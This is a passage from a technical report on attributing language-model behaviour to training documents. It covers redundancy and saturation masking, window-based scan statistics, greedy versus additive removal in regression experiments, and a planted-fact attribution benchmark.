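The outlier is hard to detect because it pulls the fitted line through its own position. Saturation, where a confident prediction leaves a token with a small gradient, can work the same way. If the model predicts an abusive passage confidently because it trained on that passage, a model trained on clean data would give the passage a lower probability and a larger gradient, so this saturation counts as masking. Saturation isn't masking when the model is confident for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, the second half of a common word is nearly certain after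 the first half in any text, so its gradient would be small in a clean model too.

Switching to negative log-odds removes the factor 1 − p in both cases, so it also enlarges the scores of tokens that any model would predict. The deletion residual in regression divides by one minus the leverage to recover what the fit would be without the point, but dividing by 1 − p does not recover what the model would have predicted without the page. Whether the change helps has to be tested, and Yu and colleagues found large gains on planted facts.

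### Redundancy

Suppose ten documents state the same false claim, and the model has a 0.5 probability of learning it from each one, independently of the others. The probability that the model learns the claim from none of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

| Documents removed | Probability that the model learns the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9990 |
| 1 | 0.9980 |
| 5 | 0.9688 |
| 8 | 0.7500 |
| 9 | 0.5000 |
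| 10 | 0 |

Removing one document lowers the probability by about 0.001, while removing all ten lowers it from near certainty to zero. The ten single effects add up to about 0.01, roughly a hundredth of the joint effect. Better approximations would not help, because even exact retraining with one document removed at a time would show almost no effect. Real training is more gradual than this lottery, but the same problem arises whenever the remaining copies are enough to teach the claim.

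*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) defines masking in terms of the set of k data points whose joint removal has the largest effect. A member of that set is masked if at least k points outside it have larger individual effects. Suppose the corpus in the toy case also contains ten unrelated documents, and removing any one of them lowers the probability by 0.002. These ten rank first by individual effect, so the ten documents that teach the claim are all masked, even though removing all ten unrelated documents would lower the probability by only about 0.02.

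Redundancy also passes the test with clean training data. If a model has seen none of the ten documents, adding one to its training data raises the probability from 0 to 0.5. The copies hide one another much as a cluster of bad points does in regression, where the remaining points hold the line in place after one is deleted. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case where two outliers move away together, the sum of their individual effects on the slope goes to zero, while the effect of removing both generally does not. The comparison fails if the other copies are harmless, such as news reports that quote a slogan to criticise it. A page promoting the slogan would then be just as hard to find, but harmless data would be hiding it.

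*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) calls it "amplification" when a group's effect greatly exceeds the sum of its members' effects, as it does here, and "cancellation" when removing a group has less effect than removing only part of it. The paper's cancellation happens between training points, whereas the cancellation in the tomato thread happens between the tokens of one page.

### Yardsticks that include the harmful data

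Influence functions measure every document against the curvature H, and H normally includes the documents under suspicion. Konrad and Kuschnig show what this does in a regression with one coefficient. If the analyst removes a set S of points, the coefficient falls by exactly

(sum of x × residual over the points in S) / (sum of x² over the points that remain)

An influence function uses the same numerator but divides by the sum of x² over all the points. Suppose that sum is 100, that ten harmful points account for 80 of it, and that their numerator is 8. The influence function predicts a fall of 8/100 = 0.08. The actual fall is 8/20 = 0.4, five times as large.

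Duplicated documents can have a similar effect on language models. TRAK, a widely used gradient method, computes its curvature from the gradients of the documents it scores. If m identical documents have gradients in a direction no other document shares, the curvature in that direction is m times what one document would produce, so each copy gets about 1/m of the score it would get alone. With 50 copies, that is about 2 percent.

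In a large corpus, a few harmful documents hardly change the overall curvature, but they can supply most of it in the direction the developer is investigating, for instance if almost no other text uses the same slur. The distortion would then be largest in that direction. This is masking in the full sense, because curvature computed from clean data would restore the scores.

Thresholds can also mask harmful data. Coalson and colleagues treat a token as toxic if its score exceeds the 99th percentile of all token scores. Suppose 3 percent of the tokens are harmful and all of them outscore every harmless one. Only the top 1 percent of tokens can exceed the threshold, so it misses two thirds of the harmful ones. If only one token in 10,000 is harmful, and these still outscore the rest, they barely move the threshold and all of them exceed it.

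One remedy is to re-estimate the normal variation after setting aside the suspected outliers. Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, do this to detect disease clusters. They find likely clusters, estimate normal variation from the remaining data, and search again using that estimate, repeating until the clusters barely change. The method requires genuine clusters to be few. As with a forward search, the first pass must leave mostly clean data.

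### Choosing the length of a window

A developer can address dilution by scoring fixed-length windows instead of whole documents. Suppose the token scores on a harmless page vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of the 20 abusive tokens vary in the same way around 1. The sum of w scores then has a standard deviation of √w. The strength of the signal is the expected extra score from the abusive tokens divided by that standard deviation.

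| Length of window in tokens | Signal in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 3.16 |
| 20 (the exact passage) | 4.47 |
| 40 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 (the whole page) | 0.45 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is highest when the window matches the passage. A shorter window leaves out tokens that carry signal, and a longer one adds tokens that carry only noise. Halving the window from this length lowers the ratio as much as doubling it does.

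Statisticians have studied this problem using scan statistics, which are methods for finding a stretch of raised values at an unknown place in a sequence. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2021) analyses the same model, with independent normal noise and an interval where the mean is higher. If the interval is known, the likelihood-ratio test for a raised mean depends only on the sum of the values inside the interval, divided by the square root of its length. The values outside have the same distribution with or without a signal, so they carry no information about it.

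*Multiple testing of local maxima for detection of peaks in 1D* (2012) gives a related result for signals that rise and fall gradually. When the peak and the smoothing curve are both bell-shaped and the noise at neighbouring positions is unrelated, the signal stands out most if the curve is as wide as the peak. If the noise is smooth over a distance ν and the peak has width b, maximising the paper's formula gives a best smoothing width of √(b² − 2ν²). For noise half as wide as the peak, this is 0.71 times the peak's width.

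Simulations in genetics show the same dependence on length. In *Quantitative phenotype scan statistic (QPSS) reveals rare variant associations with Alzheimer's disease*, the scan could be considerably less likely to find a cluster of disease-related variants when its window was much longer than the cluster. When the cluster was short and its effect small, no window length worked well.

The signal depends on where a window starts as well as how long it is. If the developer cuts each page into 100 separate windows of 20 tokens, a cut can fall in the middle of the passage, leaving each half with a signal of 2.24. Starting a new window every five tokens ensures that some window covers at least 18 of the passage's 20 tokens, which gives a signal of 4.02. It also raises the number of windows per page from 100 to 397.

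### The cost of testing many windows

Smaller units produce more scores, so more of them are high by chance. Suppose the developer scores 100 windows on each of a million 2,000-token pages and flags every window above 4.47. Under the normal distribution, a harmless window has about a 3.9 in a million chance of exceeding that limit, so about 390 of the 100 million windows are false flags. A window that exactly covers an abusive passage scores 4.47 on average, so the search finds only half of such passages.

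Raising the limit to 5.61 reduces the expected number of false windows to one, but the search then finds only 13 percent of the passages. If the limit is lowered to 3.47, the search finds 84 percent of the passages but also produces about 26,000 false windows.

Windows still do far better than the alternatives. The following table shows the results for each unit at its own threshold, set to give about 390 false flags, assuming that the windows line up with the passage.

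| Unit | Number scored | Threshold | Chance of flagging a given passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 2 billion | 5.07 | 0.05 percent |
| Window of 20 tokens | 100 million | 4.47 | 50 percent |
| Whole page | 1 million | 3.36 | 0.2 percent |

For single tokens, the last column gives the chance of flagging at least one of the 20. Windows also take less work to check, because 390 false windows contain 7,800 tokens, compared with 780,000 in 390 false pages.

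A common alternative is to use only the highest-scoring tokens, wherever they occur on the page. Yu and colleagues, for example, average the ten highest token scores. In the noise model, those ten average about 2.9 on a harmless page, and 20 abusive tokens with a mean score of 1 raise that average by less than 0.1. If the abusive tokens had a mean score of 5, the ten highest would average about 5.8 and the page would stand out. Selecting top tokens therefore works well when a few scores are very strong, while a window can also detect a run of weak ones.

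Walther's review shows that a passage needs a higher score to be found as the search covers more text. Among n tokens there are about n/w separate windows of length w, and without a signal, the highest score among them is roughly √(2 log(n/w)), using natural logarithms. In large samples, no method can reliably find a passage unless its score exceeds about that level. For a mean of 1 per token, the shortest passage that can be found reliably has about 11 tokens on a page of 2,000 tokens and about 36 in a corpus of 2 billion. A developer who already suspects the page can therefore find the 20-token sentence, but a search of the whole corpus is unreliable. Clues that narrow the search help a great deal. If the source of the pages or a keyword narrows it to 1,000 pages, on average fewer than one window without a signal will exceed a threshold of 4.47.

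In practice the developer doesn't know how long the harmful passage is. Walther explains that trying every length makes detection only slightly harder if each length has its own threshold. On a 2,000-token page, the highest score from noise alone is about 3.9 for single tokens, 3.0 for 20-token windows and 1.7 for 500-token windows. A single threshold high enough for single tokens would needlessly miss long passages. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011) likewise concludes that the best detection across all lengths appears to require thresholds that vary with length.

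The developer can also skip most window lengths. If each length tried is double the previous one, some length is always within a factor of √2 of the passage's length, and a well-placed window of that length loses at most about 16 percent of the signal. For a 28-token passage, a 20-token window has a signal of 4.47, compared with 5.29 for an exact match.

### When token scores are not independent

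These figures all assume that the noise in one token's score is unrelated to the noise in the next. That is unlikely in real text, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, a style and much of their context. If every pair of tokens in a window has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of a 20-token sum rises from 4.47 to 7.62, and the signal of the exact window falls from 4.47 to 2.63. A developer who kept the threshold calculated under independence would get about 430,000 false windows instead of 390.

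Epidemiologists have made this mistake with real data. Cases of a contagious disease tend to occur near one another even without a local cause, and Loh and Zhu show that a scan that ignores this correlation finds too many clusters. In French chickenpox records, the standard method found a hot spot in almost every time period. In brain cancer data from New Mexico, a cluster that was highly significant under the standard method was no longer significant after they accounted for correlation.

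Thresholds derived for normal noise also stop working when the noise is usually zero and occasionally large, even if its variance is the same. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (Köhne and Mies, 2025) shows that the standard statistic for scanning all lengths then grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, even without any signal. Token scores could plausibly have this shape, with most near zero and a few far from it. If only one token in ten has any noise and the overall standard deviation is still 1, a harmless token exceeds 4.47 about 2,000 times as often as the normal distribution predicts. The problem is smaller for longer windows, because the sum of many scores is closer to normally distributed.

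A safer way to set the threshold is to score windows from pages that people have checked and found harmless, and measure how often their scores exceed each candidate threshold. Shuffling a page's tokens would be a poor substitute because it destroys the correlation between neighbouring tokens.

### Grouping documents

Windows help find harm concentrated in one place, but the same harm may recur across many pages. If 100 pages each contain a 20-token passage of abuse, each page has a signal of 0.45. The total over all 100 pages has a signal of 4.47, the same as a single exact window. A developer could group pages by website or by author. If only ten of the 100 pages in a group contain abuse, the group's signal falls back to 0.45, so the grouping has to match the source of the harm as closely as a window has to match a passage.

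Neither kind of unit restores a signal that the token scores no longer contain. If saturation reduces each abusive token's contribution from 1 to 0.02 and the noise is unchanged, the exact window has a signal of only 0.09. In the redundancy example, the individual effects of the ten documents add up to 0.01, although removing them together changes the probability by 0.999. The developer can measure that joint effect only by removing the whole group and training again.

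## Regression experiments in which influential points hide one another

Refitting a linear regression takes a fraction of a second, so an experimenter can remove any group of points, compute the true effect, and compare it with a method's prediction. No one can do this with a large language model's training documents.

The best-known test data for masking are an artificial set that Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published in 1984, with 75 observations of three predictors and a response. Points 1 to 10 are bad leverage points, which have remote predictor values and responses that break the pattern of the majority. Points 11 to 14 also have remote predictor values, but their responses fit the pattern. According to R Documentation's *Hawkins, Bradu, Kass's Artificial Data*, classical methods flag only points 12, 13 and 14, so the ten bad points are masked (missed) and three good ones are swamped (wrongly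 flagged). SAS's *Robust Regression Examples* applies least median of squares, which follows the majority, to the same data and finds large residuals for the ten bad points and small ones for the four good leverage points.

### Two ways of choosing a group

Huang and colleagues ask whether an analyst can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient by dropping 1 percent of the data or less. They cite an influential microcredit trial with over 16,500 households, where dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign. Checking every group of 16 households at one second each would take more than 10⁴⁶ years, so analysts need a shortcut.

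Additive selection scores each point separately, selects the k points with the highest scores, and adds their scores to predict the effect of removing them all. The score can be an influence function estimate or the exact effect of deleting that one point. A developer who removes the top 100 documents in an attribution ranking is using additive selection.

Greedy selection removes the point with the largest effect, refits the model, rescores the remaining points, and repeats until it has removed k points.

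Huang and colleagues count a method as failing if removing some small group of points and refitting would reverse the sign, but doing so with the group the method chose does not.

### One extreme point among 1,001

One experiment used 1,000 points drawn around a line with slope −1, plus one outlier at x = y = 1,000,000. The outlier changed the fitted slope to almost exactly 1. Influence scores ranked an ordinary point first, and removing that point left the slope at 0.999. Computing the exact effect of deleting each point identified the outlier immediately.

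The researchers also tried the outlier at shorter distances:

| Outlier at x = y = | Its influence score | Actual change in slope when it is removed | Highest score of an ordinary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.85 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The outlier has nearly the same score at 10 and at 100, although removing it has ten times the effect at 100. Even at 10,000, where the score is about 100,000 times too small, the outlier ranks first. Influence functions can therefore be badly wrong about the size of an effect long before they get the ranking wrong.

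Proposition 4.3 in the paper explains why the ranking eventually fails. Place the outlier at predictors λv and response λc, where v is a fixed direction and c a positive constant, and let λ grow. As noted earlier, the outlier's influence then falls to zero, and it does so in proportion to 1/λ². The influence of any other point approaches

(s / vᵀA⁻¹v) × (t / vᵀA⁻¹v)

where A is XᵀX computed without the outlier, and s and t are constants that don't depend on λ. The left factor is the limit of the point's leverage-like term, and the right factor is the limit of its residual. In 5,000 simulated data sets for each of three, six and nine predictors, neither s nor t was ever zero, so the ordinary point always kept some influence.

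In one worked example, an outlier has predictors (λ, 0) and response λ, and two ordinary points have predictors (3, 4) and (5, 6) and responses 2 and 3. As λ grows, the outlier pulls the first coefficient toward 1, and the ordinary points then determine the second, which approaches −0.31. The influence of the point at (3, 4) on the second coefficient approaches 1/13 × 3/13 = 0.018, while the outlier's influence goes to zero. Yet removing the outlier moves the second coefficient from −0.31 to 0.50, while removing the point at (3, 4) moves it only to −0.33.

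### Ten outliers among 1,010 points

Another constructed dataset has 1,000 points with x near 0, scattered around a line of slope −1, and ten outliers near x = 25, y = 15. The fitted slope is 0.52 with the outliers and −0.99 without them. When allowed to remove ten points, additive selection chose eight outliers and two ordinary points, whether it used influence scores or exact deletion effects. It predicted that removing them would give a slope of about 0.46, but refitting without those ten points gave 0.28. Greedy selection removed exactly the ten outliers.

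Finding eight of the ten achieves little because the remaining two keep the line tilted. If we replace the random draws with their expected values and fit a line through the origin, the slopes are:

| Outliers left in the data | Slope |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0 | −1.00 |

Removing the last outlier produces about three quarters of the total change. If a search found only 80 percent of the outliers, removing them would leave the sign of the slope unchanged. A retraining test on a language model could mislead in the same way, because the behaviour may survive the removal of the flagged documents even if they include most of the documents responsible.

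Noise probably explains why additive selection missed two outliers. The tilted line passes only about 1.5 units below the average outlier, and the outliers' distances from it vary with a standard deviation of about 1.3. An outlier below the line gets a score with the wrong sign, so the score predicts that removing the outlier would raise the slope. As greedy selection removes other outliers, the line drops at x = 25, and the same outlier ends up above it.

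In a third construction, the ordinary points have almost no spread in x (a variance of 0.001), and their responses are pure noise with a variance of 1. Adding ten outliers near x = −1, y = −9 changes the slope from −1.04 to 7.40. Additive selection failed again, leaving a slope of about 5.4, while greedy selection succeeded. But the slope of −1.04 is itself noise, since the ordinary points have a true slope of zero and the standard error is about 1. Removing the outliers also removed most of the information about the slope, because they supplied about ten elevenths of the variation in x.

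Exact deletion effects solve the problem of a single outlier but not that of a cluster. Proposition 4.4, the earlier result about two outliers that move away together, concerns points at (λ, λ) and (λ, λ + c) and a line through the origin. Let S₁ be the sum of x² over all the other points, and S₂ the sum of xy. The exact effects of deleting each of the two points alone add up to

2λ²(S₁ − S₂) / ((S₁ + λ²)(S₁ + 2λ²))

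The numerator grows like λ² and the denominator like λ⁴, so the sum of the separate effects goes to zero. The effect of removing both points together approaches 1 − S₂/S₁. With S₁ = 100, S₂ = −100 and c = 0, the separate effects add up to 0.67 at λ = 10 and 0.02 at λ = 100, while the joint effect is 1.33 at λ = 10 and 1.99 at λ = 100.

### Results on real data

Additive selection also failed on real data. Removing 172 of 65,539 mouse brain cells changes the slope between the activity of two genes from 0.536 to −0.003. Removing the 656 cells chosen by additive selection only reduces it to 0.355.

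In a sample of 340 house sales in Ames, Iowa, removing three houses changes the estimated effect of each square foot of pool on the sale price from 208 dollars to −7 dollars. Removing three houses chosen by additive influence scores changes it to 40 dollars. Huang and colleagues had thinned this data set so that three houses made up about 1 percent of it.

In a sample of about 130 sparrows, removing a single bird reverses the sign of the coefficient for head length. Influence scores ranked that bird first but wrongly predicted that the sign would not change.

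The table shows which methods found a group that reversed the sign after refitting.

| Data | Additive, influence scores | Additive, exact effects | Greedy, influence scores | Greedy, exact effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme point | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ten remote outliers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Little spread in x | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mouse brain cells | No | No | Yes | Yes |
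| House prices | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparrows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four methods also succeeded on two other real data sets, about rainforest shrubs and woody plants. The failures involved points with extreme leverage, which a simple plot of the data would have revealed.

Greedy selection is slower but still practical in regression. With 75,000 points and 50 predictors, greedy selection by exact effects took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for additive selection by influence scores.

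Huang and colleagues could make greedy selection by exact effects fail only on artificial data designed to break it. They put ten outliers at almost the same spot, so that removing any one had almost no effect, and removing some ordinary points had a larger one. They consider this arrangement unrealistic for ordinary data analysis. It is more plausible for web text, where many pages copy the same passage word for word.

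### Amplification and cancellation

*Most Influential Subset Selection* traces these failures to the cross-leverage between two points, hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ. This is how far the fitted value at one point moves when the response at the other rises by one unit. If all cross-leverages are zero, the exact effects of deleting each point alone add up to the effect of deleting them together, and additive selection finds the best group.

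Copies of the same point have the highest cross-leverage for their position. For c copies, each with leverage h, the paper derives

effect of removing all copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

This amplification ratio is always greater than c and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. In the expected-value version of the ten-outlier example, each outlier has a leverage of 0.096. Removing all ten therefore changes the slope 235 times as much as removing one, whereas additive selection assumes ten times.

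Adding a second term to the influence function helps when a group's total leverage is moderate, but it doesn't remove the need for refitting when leverage is high. The exact effect of removing a group contains the series I + M + M² + …, where M is the matrix of leverages and cross-leverages within the group. An influence function keeps only the first term, and the paper suggests including the second to capture amplification. At a total leverage of 0.5, one term gives half the true effect and two terms give three quarters. For the ten outliers, whose total leverage is 0.96, two terms give only about 8 percent.

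Six points are enough to show cancellation. Five lie on or near a flat line, at (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (2, 0), and an outlier lies at (10, 10). The fitted slope is 0.9, and an analyst wants to lower it as far as possible by removing two points. Removing only the outlier lowers the slope to −0.1. Removing only (1, −1) lowers it from 0.9 to 0.88, and no other single removal lowers it. Additive selection therefore removes these two points, but the resulting slope is 0, higher than after removing the outlier alone. The point at (1, −1) appeared to raise the slope only because the outlier had distorted the fit. Greedy selection removes the outlier, refits, and then removes (2, 0), which lowers the slope to −0.3.

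For pairs like this, the paper proves that greedy selection finds the best two points if the most influential single point is one of them. Otherwise it misses the best pair, because it can't undo its first choice. Suppose two identical remote points each have leverage 0.45 and an individual effect of 1, while two identical milder points each have leverage 0.1 and an individual effect of 2. If the two pairs don't interact, removing the remote pair has an effect of 11 and removing the milder pair has an effect of 4.5. Greedy selection removes a milder point first, because its individual effect is larger, and then removes the other milder point.

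The paper also tested both approaches on predicting concrete strength with linear regression, classifying waveforms with logistic regression, and recognising handwritten digits with a two-layer neural network. Greedy selection found groups with more influence on average in all three tests, at every group size. The network's results depended on random choices in training, so the experimenters averaged over five trained networks. Retraining all five after every removal took a lot of computation even at this scale, so they used an approximate influence score to reduce it.

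### Groups chosen in advance

Adding up influence scores works better for groups specified in advance than for groups found by searching for the largest effect. Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested groups specified in advance. The summed scores correlated well with the actual effects of removing the groups, although they tended to be too small. Huang and colleagues caution that this accuracy may not carry over to a search for the most influential group. Such a search is more likely to find remote clusters, where adding up scores is least accurate.

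The same difference affects how researchers evaluate attribution methods. The Linear Datamodeling Score, a common measure, adds up a method's scores over random subsets of the training data and checks how well the totals predict the behaviour of models trained on those subsets. *Most Influential Subset Selection* raises the question of whether a high score reflects better attribution or only a closer match to the assumption that effects add up. Random subsets also rarely test the effect of removing a whole cluster. If each subset contains a random half of the data, a cluster of ten is entirely missing from only about one subset in a thousand.

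### More predictors than observations

Zhao and colleagues tested masking and swamping with 100 observations and 1,000 predictors, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution. They compared leaving out one observation at a time with the random-subset method described earlier, which they call group deletion.

Each data set contained ten planted influential points. In the masking experiment, the planted points were near-copies of the observation with the most extreme response, but with that response shifted further. In the swamping experiment, they had outlying values in 100 predictors and followed a different relationship, with the sign of the response reversed at random. A parameter μ controlled how extreme the planted points were. Both methods used a nominal false discovery rate of 5 percent.

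| Experiment | μ | One at a time: planted points found | One at a time: good points flagged | Group deletion: planted points found | Group deletion: good points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 4 | 4% | 6.7% | 78% | 0.3% |
| Masking | 7 | 50% | 14.7% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Swamping | 4 | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Swamping | 6 | 100% | 35.7% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Swamping | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

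In the last row, leaving out one observation at a time flagged the entire data set. The researchers also added ten artificial points to real gene-activity data from about 120 animals. Single deletion and group deletion both found all ten, but single deletion also flagged 58.5 percent of the other observations, while group deletion flagged 0.8 percent.

Group deletion apparently worked with subsets that contained only a few planted points, since subsets with none were rare. Each random subset held 50 of the other 99 observations, and the chance that it contained none of the other nine planted points was about 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one of 100 subsets contained none was only about 11 percent.

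The method may do less well on other kinds of data. *An algorithm-based multiple detection influence measure for high dimensional regression using expectile* (Barry, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2021) describes the method's power to detect influential points as low, and cites a 2018 study in which it failed to overcome swamping. A tenth of the points in these simulations were planted. That share is high for harmful text but not for industrial data, since Wisnowski puts the average share of outliers in many industries at 5 to 10 percent.

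### What changes with a language model

Greedy selection would be far too slow for a large training set. At the speed Kowal and colleagues measured for influence functions, scoring a million pages once would take about 13 days. Scoring them again after each of 100 removals would take more than three and a half years, not counting the time to retrain the model. Removing documents in batches would save time, but choosing each batch from a single ranking is additive selection again.

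The single extreme outlier probably has no close counterpart in a language model. In Proposition 4.3, the response can grow without limit, whereas a language model's residual for the token that occurred is one minus that token's predicted probability, so it can't exceed 1. Huang and colleagues list models with constrained residuals among the cases that still need study. Clusters are a more plausible problem, because a cluster requires only several documents that push the model in the same direction and little other data to counter them.

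These experiments are evidence that documents can mask one another, but they don't test dilution. Each row has one response and is influential as a whole, so nothing in the experiments corresponds to 20 abusive tokens on a 2,000-token page. Scoring smaller units would not prevent masking. If a page repeats the same abuse in five places, removing any one window leaves four others from which the model can learn it, while removing the page removes all five.

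Larger units, such as whole websites, can help with masking if the developer retrains without them. If the ten remote outliers all came from one website, refitting without that website would reverse the slope, but the sum of their influence scores would predict only a small change.

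## Experiments with planted facts

To test for dilution, researchers need to know which documents a model learned something from, and real training data don't include that information. They therefore invent facts, train a model on documents that state them, ask the model about them, and check whether an attribution method ranks those documents first.

Yu and colleagues built the most direct test of this kind, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. It has two tasks, and it varies how many documents state each fact and whether the training data also contain misleading documents.

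### The invented facts

The Function Bindings task teaches functions that return the same value for every input. The function f7, for example, always returns v7. Both names are new tokens added to the vocabulary, so they can't have appeared in the model's earlier training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, unit tests and cheat sheets. Each document has about 250 tokens and demonstrates its function only on numbers outside the range 1 to 100. The query "The output of f7(67) is" uses a number inside that range and a phrase that no document about f7 contains, so the model has to apply the rule instead of repeating a sentence from the documents.

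The Rule Routings task teaches rules for sending objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. Each object has four yes-or-no properties, and only one determines its queue. A suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch, for example, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. A document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The query uses a different noun, such as "valise", and a combination of properties that the documents never show.

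The main experiments use 50 facts, up to 50 documents per fact and 200 queries. For each setting, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-4B three times, ordering the data with a different random seed each time. The models learned most of the facts. Accuracy on Function Bindings was 89 percent with one document per fact and 100 percent with five or more. On Rule Routings it rose from 69 percent with three documents per fact to 96 percent with 50.

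A second version of Function Bindings adds a distractor to the training data for every document about f7. Each distractor is a line of about 12 tokens, such as "The output of g7(31) is v7", that copies the wording of the query and ends in the right answer but describes another function.

### Recall with more documents per fact

The comparison includes these methods:

- Grad-Dot multiplies the document's gradient by the query's gradient and uses no curvature.
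- TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
- EK-FAC is the influence function described earlier.
- LoGra is similar but compresses the gradients before it applies the curvature.
- TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection and corrects for curvature. It then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability that the model gives the document's tokens.
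- TrackStar corrects compressed gradients for curvature and rescales each one to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
- BM25 is the keyword search formula described earlier.

The table shows Recall@N on Function Bindings without distractors, where N is the number of documents per fact. A random ranking would score 0.02 at every N.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
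| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recall falls as documents are added, but much of TRAK's collapse comes from compressing its gradients. With about 32 times as many numbers per gradient, TRAK still finds half of the documents at N = 50.

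The comparison changes both the number of documents per fact and the number of times the model read each document, because Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps. The model read each document 200 times at N = 1 and only four times at N = 50.

Masking could still explain part of the fall, because curvature shrinks a direction that 50 documents share, as it does with duplicates. As N grows, the shared fact counts for less relative to features specific to single documents. Grad-Dot uses no curvature and doesn't fall, but it starts at chance, so it has no room to fall. For EK-FAC, distorted curvature can't be the main problem, because a repair described below raises its recall to 1.00 at every N without changing the curvature.

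Recall also doesn't measure whether any single document is needed. All 50 can rank highly even if none of them is.

*TRAK* (2023), which introduced that method, averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to handle duplicated examples. Yu and colleagues scored with a single model. Averaging would probably not have fixed the low recall at N = 50, because a random half of the data would still contain about 25 of the 50 documents.

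The number of facts mattered less than the number of documents for most methods, but EK-FAC was an exception. With ten documents per fact, its recall fell from 0.67 for 50 facts to 0.22 for 100.

### Recall with distractors

Distractors lowered recall more than repetition did. Averaged over the five values of N, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.06, and both versions of TRAK fell to zero. BM25 still averaged 0.96, because the function's name appears in the query and the correct documents but not in the distractors.

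TRAK failed because it weights each document by one minus the average probability, and the model had almost memorised the fact documents. This factor was only 0.007 to 0.009 for the fact documents, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which the model fitted less well. Each distractor therefore got about 20 to 30 times the weight of a fact document, and a distractor ranked first for every query. Dropping the factor raised recall to 0.85 at N = 1, but recall was still zero at N = 50.

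The gradient methods did poorly on Rule Routings even without distractors. The best of them, EK-FAC, scored 0.19, while BM25 scored 1.00 because the documents share their property words with the query.

### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues tried two changes that work with most gradient methods. One computes the training documents' gradients from the negative log-odds instead of cross-entropy. This divides each token's gradient by one minus the token's probability, which undoes saturation.

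Suppose a document contains an answer token with a probability of 0.99 and a score of 0.02, and the name of an unrelated object with a probability of 0.2 and a score of 0.4. Dividing each score by one minus the probability (0.01 and 0.8) gives 2 for the answer and 0.5 for the object. The answer now contributes four times as much as the object, instead of a twentieth as much.

The other change averages only the highest token scores in each document, usually the top ten.

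In one example, switching from cross-entropy to negative log-odds moved a document that states the queried fact from rank 582 of 1,000 to first. In a Rule Routings example, the same switch moved a document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. That document's highest scores shifted from irrelevant object names to the words "Cedar" and "Birch", which determine the answer.

The clearest demonstration uses Grad-Dot on one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact:

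| | Average of all tokens | Average of the top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Neither change alone is enough here, but together they rank every fact document above all other documents. For the six methods that produce token scores and normally use cross-entropy, the two changes raised average recall across all tasks and settings by between 35 (TrackStar) and 72 (Grad-Dot) percentage points.

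### What each repair corrects

The appendices report the repairs separately, averaged over N. They also include negative log-odds scores summed over the whole document, which separate the effect of dropping tokens from that of document length. TrackStar has no separate sum, because it rescales every gradient to length 1.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, average | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, average | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top ten |
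|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings, TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.91 | – | 0.96 |
| With distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | – | 0.13 |
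| Rule Routings, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rule Routings, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Rule Routings, TrackStar | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | – | 0.32 |

On Function Bindings without distractors, the loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement, raising Grad-Dot from 0.07 to 0.99 while still averaging every token. This is strong evidence that saturation had hidden the signal.

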